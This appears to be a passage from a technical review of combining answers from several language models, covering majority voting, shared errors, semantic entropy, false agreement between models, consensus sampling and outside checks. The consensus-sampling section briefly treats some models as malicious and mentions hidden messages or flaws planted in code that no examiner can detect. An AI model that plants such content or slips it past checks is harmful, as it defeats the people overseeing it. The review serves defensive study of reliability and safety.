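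Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked for such questions in mathematics, drawing 200 samples per problem on 128 problems from each of two collections, MATH and the harder AIME. On MATH, the most frequent answer was wrong on 3.9% to 25.8% of the problems, depending on the model. On those problems, a single wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of the wrong responses. On AIME, the most frequent answer was wrong on 3.9% to 75.8% of the problems, but the errors were more scattered, and the most common one made up 20% to 63% of the wrong responses. After 200 samples, further sampling is likely to change the most frequent answer only if another answer is almost as frequent. Switching to another model doesn't always help either, since the models converged on the same wrong answer on 53% of the MATH problems that several of them got wrong.

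### Two worlds that produce the same answers

Even a cleverer rule cannot reliably recognise the shared error from the answers alone. In one possible case, the correct answer is (0, 0) and four instances share an error. In another, the correct answer is (4, 0) and three instances make separate mistakes. The seven answers are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only those answers returns the same output in both, and that output is right in at most one of them.

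Collecting more answers does not help. Suppose each instance answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability 0.6, and "yes" could be either the correct answer or the shared error. Any given set of votes is as likely in one case as in the other. A rule that returns "yes" with probability s is therefore right with probability s if "yes" is correct and 1 − s if it is the error. These probabilities add up to 1, so no rule can do better than 50% in both cases, however many instances vote. The example of the two blocs with accuracies of 90% and 60% used the same kind of swap between truth and error across a whole dataset.

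Asking the instances how confident they are does not solve the problem if they are as confident in the shared error as they would be in the truth. For human crowds, *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018) proves a related limit on any method that picks the most popular answer after correcting for confidence.

Taking a majority vote is in effect a bet that the majority is right more often than it is wrong, which is often reasonable. Kohli's judges were right on 90.9% of the items on which they all agreed, but that figure does not identify the 9.1% they got wrong.

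To tell whether models agree because they are right or because they share an error, a system needs information that differs between the two cases. Known correct answers to similar questions can provide it. For example, if people have checked enough essays to know that models overrate a certain style, they can lower the scores of new essays in that style. This works only for errors that recur in a recognisable form.

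Asking people to predict others' answers can also help identify a correct minority answer, because people who know the truth may expect to be outvoted. The surprisingly popular rule uses these predictions to choose the answer that gets more votes than people expected. MIT News reported that it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting in tests on people. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no such consistent gain with language models.

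The reasoning behind the answers may also differ in quality. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) represents a shared bias as a hidden on/off variable that, when on, makes many agents more likely to give the same wrong answer. The goal is a procedure that can accept a sound argument from a minority. A language model acting as the auditor can do this only when it does not share the bias.

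The most direct solution is to observe something that depends on the truth. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) describes an experiment where a model reads three reports about an operational record, such as whether a software feature is switched on. The researchers chose the true value at random, so the model cannot know it from training and cannot tell three wrong reports from three right ones. In the alternative condition, a program reads the record directly and writes down the value without asking the model to agree.

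### The ceiling on choosing among answers

In the seven-instance example, one instance gave the correct answer, so a selector with perfect judgement could have chosen it. On some questions, though, every instance is wrong. The all-wrong rate β is the share of such questions.

A selection rule always returns one of the answers it receives, so it is wrong whenever all of them are wrong. If this happens on a share β of the questions, the rule's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the imaginary selector that reaches this limit an oracle, because it picks a correct answer whenever one exists. The limit applies to votes, Krum, the medoid and routers, which send each question to the model that seems most suitable.

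A combining rule can score far below the ceiling. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 MNLI items, which gives β = 5.1% and a ceiling of 94.9%. Their majority vote was correct on 72.0% of items. On the other 22.9%, at least one judge gave the correct label but the majority vote did not select it.

A pool of models can have a high ceiling even if none of them is good at the task. Four programs that always answer A, B, C and D respectively have β = 0 on any four-option test. An oracle choosing among them would score 100%, but their answers don't depend on the questions. Adding a model to a pool, even one that only guesses, can lower β but never raise it.

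### Why pairwise correlation does not determine β

The correlation ρ describes pairs of models, whereas β depends on all of them failing together. Chen proves that ρ does not determine β when there are three or more models. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions. Each row below shows one way their errors could overlap.

| Equally likely outcomes | ρ for every pair | β | Accuracy of a majority vote |
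|---|---|---|---|
| No model is wrong, or one particular pair is wrong (4 outcomes) | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Every combination of right and wrong (8 outcomes) | 0 | 1/8 | 50% |
| Exactly one model is wrong, or all three are (4 outcomes) | 0 | 1/4 | 75% |

In every row, any two models are both wrong on a quarter of the questions, as independent models would be. The rows therefore can't be told apart by each model's accuracy and the correlation of every pair. A lower β can also go with a less accurate vote. In the first row, at least one model is always right, but the other two outvote it on three quarters of the questions.

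Estimating β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, requires an answer key but not a working selection rule. The most that a selection rule could gain over the best single model is that model's error rate minus β, so this limit can be calculated before anyone builds the rule.

### All-wrong questions across 67 models

Chen made this count in June 2026 with 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open-weight models. Some tests used only some of these models.

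| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| MATH-Hard | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% | 0–3% |
| GPQA-Diamond science, free form | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

On MATH-500, the best single model answered 83.6% of the questions correctly. Perfect selection among the models' answers would have raised this to 94.8%, a gain of 11.2 points. Every model was wrong on the remaining 5.2% (β = 0.052). Chen compared this observed β with predictions from pairwise correlations. A statistical model with one hidden factor and an average latent correlation of 0.78 predicted 0.021. Using each pair's own correlation raised the prediction only to 0.023, and another form of dependence,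 which allows more extreme joint failures, gave 0.026.

Using ρ = 0.53 instead of the latent correlation in the one-factor model lowers the prediction to 0.0016, which makes the observed rate look 32 times the prediction. Chen reports making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis. With the latent correlation, the observed rate is about 2.5 times the prediction, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4.

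Chen attributes the excess to a small set of questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose that 5% of questions are of this kind and that each model independently gets 20% of the others wrong. Two models are then both wrong on 8.8% of all questions, and ten models are all wrong on 5.0%. Adding more models cannot reduce this rate below 5%, whereas a Gaussian model fitted to the same pairs predicts a β that keeps falling towards zero as the pool grows. Chen's explanation therefore implies that the ratio of the observed to the predicted rate should rise with the size of the pool. In Chen's data, it rose from 1.0 for pairs of models to 2.5 for the full pool.

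The evidence rests on few questions. Chen found 17 questions out of 330 that every model got wrong, while the one-factor prediction is about seven. Ten faulty answer keys or grading errors would account for the excess. The choice of models may also have made failures more common. Chen left out models designed for long reasoning, and the best model's score of 83.6% is low for this test. *Learning to Refine* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 90.6% on MATH-500 for a model with only 7 billion parameters, trained on a larger reasoning model's solutions. The two scores are not directly comparable, because Chen's covers only the 330 questions that every model answered.

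The programming test avoids part of this issue because Chen kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution. On that test, the observed β was 3.1 times the prediction, with an interval from 1.5 to 6.2, but this estimate depends on just five problems.

### The same science questions in two formats

GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. For each question in multiple-choice form, at least one of the 52 models chose the correct option. Chen removed the options and asked 18 models for free-form answers to 79 questions. On ten of these, all 18 models were wrong. Chen attributes the difference to the format, because the subject was the same.

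Guessing explains at least part of it. If 52 models independently picked answers at random from four options, all of them would be wrong on about three in ten million questions. An oracle gets credit for every lucky guess, although no real selector could tell a lucky guess from knowledge. The free-form questions were also harder. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% for the 11 models tested on both versions.

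The size of the effect is less certain. The free-form pool was smaller, and smaller pools tend to have a higher β. Five language models graded the answers by majority vote, so the grading could also contain shared errors. β rose to 24.1% when Chen required all five graders to accept an answer, and fell to 3.8% when one grader's approval was enough.

### How much of the possible gain is achievable

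Chen tested whether a router could come close to perfect selection among 15 models on a mixture of four standard tests. Perfect selection would have gained 4.4 points over the best single model. On held-out questions, a router that used each question's wording and subject was right on 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for the best model. That is about 9% of the possible gain, and the uncertainty is large enough that the true gain could be zero or negative. Two more elaborate routers did worse than the best single model. GPT-5-mini, given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the best model and gained nothing.

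Chen tested plain voting by forming all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models and comparing each group's majority answer with that of its best model. On average, the majority was 2 points less accurate on the mixed tests and 10 points less accurate on MMLU-Pro, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. The prompts apparently contained little information about which model would be right when the models disagreed.

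### The error floor in a Gaussian model

Even if β is zero, a vote can have an error rate that no number of models will remove. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate this floor for true-or-false questions. Each model has a hidden score

Z = √r U + √(1 − r) ξ,

where U is a factor common to all the models and ξ is separate for each one. Both follow the standard normal distribution. A model errs if Z falls below a threshold chosen to give it the error rate ε. The latent correlation is r (the paper writes ρ).

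For a given U, the models err independently, so in an unlimited pool the majority is wrong whenever U is low enough to push each model's error probability above one half. This happens with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √r),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With ε = 25% and r = 0.55, the floor is 18%. Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other way of using the votes can do better in this model when all the models are equally accurate.

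The all-wrong rate still approaches zero in the same model. Each model has some chance of being right however low U is, so an unlimited pool always contains a correct answer. An oracle would never fail, but a rule that uses only the votes is wrong 18% of the time because it cannot identify the correct minority. Adding models can therefore lower β without making the combined answer more accurate.

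Turkmen and colleagues found that their Gaussian model fitted real errors well. They gave 12 language models 8,366 true-or-false statements based on medical exam questions and estimated the correlation between each pair's errors. Their simulations closely matched how often different numbers of models were wrong on the same statement, including the rare cases in which nine or more were wrong. Chen reached the opposite conclusion about Gaussian models, but used a much larger pool and open-ended questions. Both results could be right, since the excess Chen found grows with the size of the pool.

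The practical gains were again small. Turkmen and colleagues added models one at a time, choosing whichever contributed the most new information about the correct label. Their best panel of five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The strongest single model, GPT-5-chat, was wrong on about 16.9% of the statements. On MMLU, their panel of six had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with about 15.0% for GPT-4.1 alone.

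Using every available model made the results worse. The decision rule learns from labelled examples which answer usually goes with each pattern of votes. Twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns, and the rule had only about 6,700 statements to learn from. On MMLU, the error rate with all 13 models was 17.1%, higher than that of the best model alone.

### Producing an answer that no instance gave

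The proof of the ceiling assumes that the output is one of the original answers, so it doesn't cover averaging, which can produce a number that no instance gave. If the correct value is 10 and two instances answer 8 and 12, both are wrong but their mean is right. For text, a model can read all the answers and write a new one, which is called synthesis.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to synthesize a new answer from four of its own solutions to a mathematics problem. When all four were wrong, the new answer was right 5.9% of the time, whereas any rule that selects one of the four would score zero. When exactly one was right, the new answer was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 18.8% for a majority vote.

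When a model answers correctly after being shown four wrong solutions, it may have combined useful steps from them, or it may have solved the problem again from scratch. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) tested this on 60 competition problems by giving the same 4-billion-parameter model either the problem with four earlier solutions or the problem alone.

| Correct solutions among the four | Synthesis | Fresh attempt | Vote on the four |
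|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When all four solutions were wrong, showing them to the model and asking it to synthesize an answer lowered its accuracy by 12 points compared with a fresh attempt. Synthesis still solved some of these problems, which choosing among the four could not do. When two or more solutions were correct, synthesis scored higher than a fresh attempt and voting scored higher still, though the difference between synthesis and voting could be due to chance. When only one was correct, synthesis also scored higher than a fresh attempt, but that difference could be due to chance too.

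The wrong solutions may have influenced the model's answer. On the AIME problems, 84.5% of its wrong answers after synthesis matched one of the four it had read. Attempts made without seeing those answers matched them 37.1% of the time. Yet solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, by 16 points, so repeating a relevant mistake cannot be the only explanation. The model also wrote less when it had solutions to read, averaging about 1,700 tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 8,300, so it may have reasoned less.

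Synthesis can combine partial information from different candidate solutions. In another test by Farmanfarmaian, the answer was the sum of two numbers, each of which appeared in a different wrong solution. The model found the sum 76.7% of the time when given the solutions and never without them. This was a simple case, and the test does not measure how often the model combines information on ordinary problems. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports gains from repeating the synthesis step many times, which Farmanfarmaian did not test.

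*The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to combine eight solutions into one. On the HMMT24 competition, it was right 17.0% of the time, although only 16.1% of the sets of eight contained a correct solution. The solutions came from a model answering without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, that model solved 22.5% of the problems on its own, so scoring above 16.1% did not require combining the eight solutions.

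A new attempt adds an answer to the pool, which can lower β, but the system must then decide whether to use that answer. If the four earlier solutions agree on a wrong answer and the fifth is right, a vote still returns the wrong one.

Calculation and proof search can also produce answers that no instance gave. A program can work out a sum from the original figures or keep searching until a proof checker accepts a proof. A checker that only filters the existing answers can't do this, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out that it has no correct answer to select when all the candidates are wrong. But it can reject all of them and so prompt a new search.

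New evidence can help even when every earlier answer is wrong. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* includes test cases in which all three reports are wrong. No vote among those reports can return the true value, but a program that reads the source record gets it directly.

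## Detecting shared errors, declining to answer and checking from outside

A system that cannot identify the right answer may still be able to detect questions it is likely to get wrong. It can then decline to answer them, or send them to a person or program that can check. Disagreement among the instances is the easiest warning sign to obtain, since the system has already collected their answers.

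### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely a set of answers spreads over clusters of meaning. If a share pₖ of the answers falls in cluster k, the entropy is

−Σ pₖ log pₖ.

For ten answers, the entropy is 0 if all ten share a cluster, 0.33 if one differs from the rest, 0.69 if they split evenly between two clusters, and 2.30 if no two agree. The system declines to answer when the entropy exceeds a chosen threshold.

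In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) put two answers in one cluster if each entails the other. They tested six models on five sets of questions and measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Semantic entropy, computed from these clusters, averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy computed only from the probabilities of the exact wordings. Some false alarms came from the clustering. For example, one model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", and the program treated these as different answers.

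The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a similar one. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method does not help with errors that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data.

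### Unanimous errors have zero entropy

If every answer lands in one cluster, the entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so a threshold on entropy cannot separate unanimous errors from correct unanimous answers. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, counted these errors on medical exam questions, taking eight samples per question from Qwen3-8B. On the MedQA test, all eight samples agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. Of the unanimous answers on MedMCQA, another exam collection, 22.3% were wrong, as were 79.0% on a set written to challenge experts.

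In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) studied the wrong answers of four models on seven datasets. Depending on the dataset, all the samples fell into one cluster for 39% to 99% of the questions with a wrong answer. The 99% figure probably overstates how often the samples agreed, because it comes from summaries of financial texts with easily confused names, and the program merged answers whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.90. Merging answers with different meanings makes the entropy too low, as Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*. On the same summaries, a score that used the exact similarities instead of clusters reached an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-5.4, while ordinary semantic entropy did no better than guessing. The samples must therefore have differed in ways that the clustering hid.

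Token probabilities, which show how confidently a model chose each piece of text, can reveal uncertainty behind a unanimous answer. In the single-cluster cases, Pawar and colleagues found that wrong answers typically had more uncertain tokens than right ones on six of the seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of the wrong answers looked more confident than the median right answer, and an uninformative score would give 50%.

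Common misconceptions are especially hard to catch with semantic entropy. On TruthfulQA, a test built around them, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for this method.

High agreement among a model's samples can also be weaker evidence of a correct answer for one model than for another. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 students each drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI models released in 2025. On graduate-level science questions, the majority answer of gpt-4.1-mini was right 52% of the time overall and 64% when at least 80% of its samples agreed. The larger gpt-4.1 reached that level of agreement more often, but its majority answer was then right only 52% of the time, compared with 48% overall. Some of the agreement was on the options' letters rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, gpt-4.1-mini kept the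 same answer in every order on only 35% of them.

### Entropy over several models

If one model makes the same mistake every time, a second model may still disagree. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the entropy over answers pooled from several models. Suppose a system collects 40 answers. If all 40 come from a model that always makes the same mistake, the entropy is zero. If ten come from that model and 30 from three others that all answer correctly, the entropy is 0.56, and a majority vote also returns the right answer. If all four models always make the same mistake, the entropy is zero again.

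Till and colleagues formed teams from 15 open-weight models with 6 billion to 141 billion parameters and tested them on 11 sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Each team took 40 samples per question, or slightly fewer when 40 did not divide evenly among its members. The researchers compared each team with its individual members, giving each member as many samples as the whole team. The table shows the average improvement for 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models.

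| Measure | Compared with the best member | Compared with the median member |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the vote | +1.3% | +3.7% |
| AUROC of the entropy | +1.8% | +5.6% |
| Accuracy when declining high-entropy questions, averaged over thresholds | +2.8% | +5.4% |

In 92% of these teams, the team's entropy separated right from wrong answers better than its best member's entropy did. The teams overlap heavily because they all draw on the same 15 models, so this is weaker evidence than 586 separate tests would be. When Till and colleagues matched the members' abilities but did not require them to be strong, only 68% of teams beat their best member on this measure. Weak models often disagree with correct answers, which raises the entropy on questions the team gets right.

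Stronger teams gained more reliably, although other studies found that strong models' errors overlap more. Till and colleagues suggest that a strong model also repeats its own mistakes more consistently, which leaves more mistakes for a second model to reveal. They did not test this explanation.

A method that needs less compute has a second model read the first model's answer once and measures how low a probability the second model assigns to it. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that this worked better than measures of the first model's own uncertainty that use about as much compute. Semantic entropy did better still, but takes ten to a hundred times more compute per question. Neither approach detects an error that the second model also makes. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which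 adds differences between models to the entropy within one model, warns that its uncertainty score can be too low if the models share training data or biases.

### False agreement between two models

Gorbett and colleagues studied what disagreement misses in a simple setting, where two models separately judge whether a claim is true. They call it false agreement when both accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors on those claims. The covariance of the two error indicators is the probability that both models err, minus p₁p₂. It also equals ρ times the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Therefore

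false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, both accept 2.5%, so disagreement exposes only half of the better model's errors. If both accept 5%, the maximum possible, disagreement exposes none of that model's errors.

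The study covered 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The five datasets contained short factual statements, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, inferences from one text to another, and the sentiment of film reviews. For each claim, Gorbett and colleagues recorded the probability each model gave the answer "Yes, it is true". They also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether a claim is true.

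When thresholds were set so that answers and probes accepted equally many claims, two models' answers both accepted 13.3% of false claims, and two probes both accepted 9.1%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the formula's first term, p₁p₂, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4% because probes made fewer errors. The correlation term hardly changed (4.0% for answers and 3.7% for probes). On average, a second probe disagreed with only about 40% of the better probe's errors. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but made little difference to false agreement.

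### The consistency floor

Calculating false agreement requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues also derive a minimum that can be calculated without this knowledge. They pair each claim with its complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, they pair the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 with the claim that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims in a pair, they have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows which one. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, and false agreement cannot be lower.

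In the paper's example, two models judge 100 such pairs. Both accept the false claim in ten of them, so false agreement is 10%. In six of those ten pairs, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In each of the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which the paper calls a flip. A flip is consistent, so it can't be distinguished from a correct judgement without an answer key.

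Unlabelled judgements put almost no upper limit on false agreement. If the two models accept the same claim in 90 of the 100 pairs, false agreement could be anywhere from 6% to 90%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that these limits cannot be narrowed without further assumptions, because swapping the true and false claims in a pair leaves the models' judgements unchanged.

They also express the problem as a risk. Among the pairs on which two models accept the same claim, the risk is the share on which that claim is false. In the example this is 10 out of 90, or 11%, and the floor certifies 6 out of 90, or about 7%. For the models' answers, the median risk over model pairs was between 8% and 37% on three of the datasets, and the floor certified between 2% and 11%. On short factual statements, the risk was below 3%. The 37% and 11% in the paper's abstract are the tops of these ranges, not averages.

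The share of false agreement that the floor catches depends on how the models go wrong. Many models tended to answer yes to everything, so they often contradicted themselves, and the floor caught 71% to 98% of false agreement. Once the thresholds removed this tendency, it caught 30% to 78%. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, it caught as little as 5% on one dataset, where 73% of the shared errors were flips by both probes. Training a model to be consistent can therefore bring the floor close to zero without removing the errors it shares with other models, so a low floor does not show that two models rarely share errors.

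The guarantee also requires the two statements in each pair to be complements, so that exactly one of them is true. "Some patients improved" and "Some patients did not improve" can both be true, so two models that accept both may be right, yet the floor would count a shared error. Gorbett and colleagues built their pairs from existing datasets, but a deployed system would have to generate them, probably with a language model. Mistakes in that step would make the floor unreliable.

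### Ranking agreed claims for review

The floor gives a rate, but a reviewer also needs to know which agreed claims to check. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the activations of both models to rank the claims that both probes accept. On new claims from the dataset it was trained on, the detector's AUROC was 0.82 with one type of probe and 0.73 with another. On other datasets, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66.

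A reviewer who checked the top-ranked 10% of claims in a familiar dataset would find 31% to 48% of them false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. The advantage was smaller on unfamiliar datasets and nearly disappeared for common misconceptions, where 40% of the top-ranked claims were false, compared with 36% of a random selection. In 67 of 428 cases with the first type of probe, the transferred detector ranked claims worse than chance, which would direct reviewers away from the errors.

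A shared-error detector that used only the better of the two models did slightly better than one that used both, and classifiers trained only to recognise true claims reached 0.90. The shared errors could be detected in each model separately, so one more accurate detector was more useful than comparing two weak ones.

### Consensus sampling

Another approach makes declining part of the aggregation rule. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, consider k models, of which at least s are assumed to be safe, though nobody knows which. The rest may be malicious. The method needs the probability that each model gives to any possible output. For one prompt, it works as follows:

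1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Return y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k.
4. Otherwise, start again. After R failed attempts, decline to answer.

An output is therefore unlikely to pass if only a few models would have produced it. The guarantee follows from the third step. In one round, the probability of drawing y is the average of the probabilities that the k models give it. Multiplying by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s smallest of these, which cannot exceed the average over the s safest models. Summing this bound over all unsafe outputs and R rounds shows that the risk of returning an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The guarantee holds for any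 definition of "unsafe", so users don't have to specify one.

Suppose there are three models, with s = 2, and three possible outputs. A and B are safe, and X is unsafe. Models 1 and 2 each produce X one time in a thousand, while model 3 is malicious and always produces it.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
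| A | 60% | 30% | 0% | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 39.9% | 69.9% | 0% | 19.95% | 36.6% | 55% |
| X | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | 33.4% | 0.3% |

Picking a model at random would return X a third of the time. With up to ten rounds, consensus sampling returns X about 0.28% of the time, within the guaranteed limit of 1%, and declines to answer 1.3% of the time.

Now suppose model 2 has the same flaw as model 3, so that only one model is safe. The average of the two smallest values is then zero for A and B but 50% for X. The system returns X 99.9% of the time. The theorem still holds, but the safest two models now have an average risk of about 50%, and ten times that is more than 100%, so the theorem no longer limits the risk. Setting s = 1 would keep the chance of returning X to 1%, but the system would decline to answer the other 99% of the time. The same reasoning applies if "unsafe" means "wrong"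 and most models give a high probability to the same wrong answer.

The method also declines too often if the safe models rarely produce the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues measure the safe models' overlap by taking the lowest probability any of them gives each output and summing over all outputs. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the system declines with probability at most 0.9ᴿ after R rounds, which is 35% for ten rounds and 12% for 20. With an overlap of 0.001, it takes nearly 1,400 rounds to guarantee an answer half the time, and the limit on the risk also rises to nearly 1,400 times that of the safe models. Long texts can have far less overlap, because two models seldom give much probability to the same exact wording. The guarantee covers only one prompt at a time, so risk can build up with repeated use.

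Kalai and colleagues accept these drawbacks because some dangers can't be found by examining an output. They cite proofs that no examiner, however capable, can reliably detect certain hidden messages or flaws planted in code. A later method in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) does judge outputs. If one turns out to be unsafe, the system stops sampling from the model that gave it the highest probability on similar tasks.

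### What an outside check adds

Suppose that unanimous answers are right 90% of the time. Another sample from the same model will almost certainly agree, whether the answer is right or wrong, so its agreement leaves the figure at about 90%. If a check accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, 98% of the answers it accepts are right, but the figure stays at 90% if it also accepts 95% of the wrong answers.

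The usefulness of a check depends mainly on how often it accepts the errors that the instances share. A verifier may catch most ordinary mistakes and still be useless against these. This is a danger when the verifier is another language model, because the earlier formula for false agreement also applies to the verifier and the model it checks.

Running code shows how a program behaves, regardless of how many models expected it to work. But a test is reliable only if its expected result is correct. Suppose several models write a calendar program that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, and one of them also writes the test. If the test expects 29 February 1900 to exist, the program passes. A test based on a published calendar would reveal the error. Even when the expected results are correct, a program can pass every test and still fail on cases the tests don't cover.

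A proof checker is stricter because it confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. It does not confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. If a model accidentally adds contradictory assumptions when translating a problem into formal language, any conclusion follows from them, and the checker will accept a valid proof of it. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

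Some claims can be checked with a lookup alone. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that, on questions about citations, entropy tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and concluded that these questions need an external lookup. A library catalogue can show whether a cited paper exists, but not whether it supports the claim.

### Retrieved evidence and a limit on errors

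Wang and colleagues used retrieved documents to test the unanimous medical answers. The model wrote search queries to find support for other options, a program retrieved documents from a medical collection, and all eight instances answered again with those documents. On three exam datasets, the majority abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. The documents caused the changes, since telling the model to play devil's advocate without any documents overturned none of the 746 answers on MedQA, and irrelevant documents overturned only 1% of the wrong ones.

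Most shared errors remained, however, possibly because the model that made them also wrote the queries and read the results. On MedQA, checking with the documents and a neutral instruction overturned 12.0% of wrong answers (12 of 100) and 3.6% of right ones (about 23 of 646), so roughly two thirds of the overturned answers had been correct. A changed answer is therefore better treated as a reason to decline to answer than as a correction.

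Wang and colleagues then combined this test with a score for how well the eight explanations support one another, and used questions with known answers to set a threshold for declining. For each possible threshold, the program counts the errors among the questions it would answer. If seven of 100 answers are wrong, for example, a true error rate of 15% or more is unlikely, since a rate of exactly 15% would produce seven or fewer errors only 1.2% of the time. The program requires stronger evidence than usual because it tries many thresholds. Among those that pass, it keeps the one that lets it answer the most questions. If later questions resemble those used to set the threshold, the error rate among answered questions stays below the target with a stated probability.

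With a target error rate of 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. The target was loose, because answering every unanimous question would have given an error rate of 13.4%. More calibration questions made a target of 10% possible, but the system answered only 22%. The limit applies to the type of question used for calibration. When Wang and colleagues pooled two medical datasets with different error rates, no threshold met any of the targets they tried.

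### Human review of a sample

Calibration needs correct answers, so people usually have to check some of the system's output. A team that reviews only disagreements will never see a unanimous error, so the sample must include questions on which every instance agreed. If reviewers check 100 randomly chosen unanimous answers and find 13 wrong, the true rate is probably between 7% and 21%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 checks with no errors. A detector like the one Gorbett and colleagues trained can direct reviewers to riskier answers, but those answers are not typical, so estimating the overall rate still requires a random sample.

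Human reviewers can share the models' errors too. Many of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA come from people, and seeing a model's answer can influence a reviewer's judgement. Wang and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which doctors who saw wrong suggestions from a language model lost 14 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy, despite training in the use of AI. Reviewers can avoid this influence by writing down their own answer before seeing the models' answer.

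## Requiring the models to differ

A diversity requirement is a rule that the instances a system combines must differ in a stated way, for example in model family or in the evidence they read. Its purpose is to make shared errors rarer, whereas declining to answer and checking from outside deal with those errors after the instances have made them. Software engineers tried the same approach with human programmers long before language models, and their experiments show how much separate development reduces shared failures.

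### What a requirement can demand

| What must differ | How to check compliance | What the instances may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Read the temperature and seed settings | Everything the model has learned |
| Prompts | Compare the prompts | The model and its evidence |
| Model family | Compare developers and model names | Training data, biases, evidence |
| Votes per family (a cap) | Count the votes | Errors common to several families |
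| Training data or architecture | Inspect the developers' records | Difficult questions, evidence |
| Evidence or tools | Trace every source in the logs | Errors in the models themselves |

The requirements that are easiest to check do the least to make models differ. An auditor can quickly confirm a temperature setting, but two runs of one model at that setting still have the same gaps in knowledge. A requirement that models be trained on different data is harder to check, because most commercial developers keep the necessary records private.

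A cap on votes per family is useful when a panel has more instances than families. With five votes and at most two per family, an error confined to one family cannot get a majority. But names are an unreliable guide to lineage. The Google and Writer models that gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time would count as two families by name.

### Proposals for diverse modules and separate evidence

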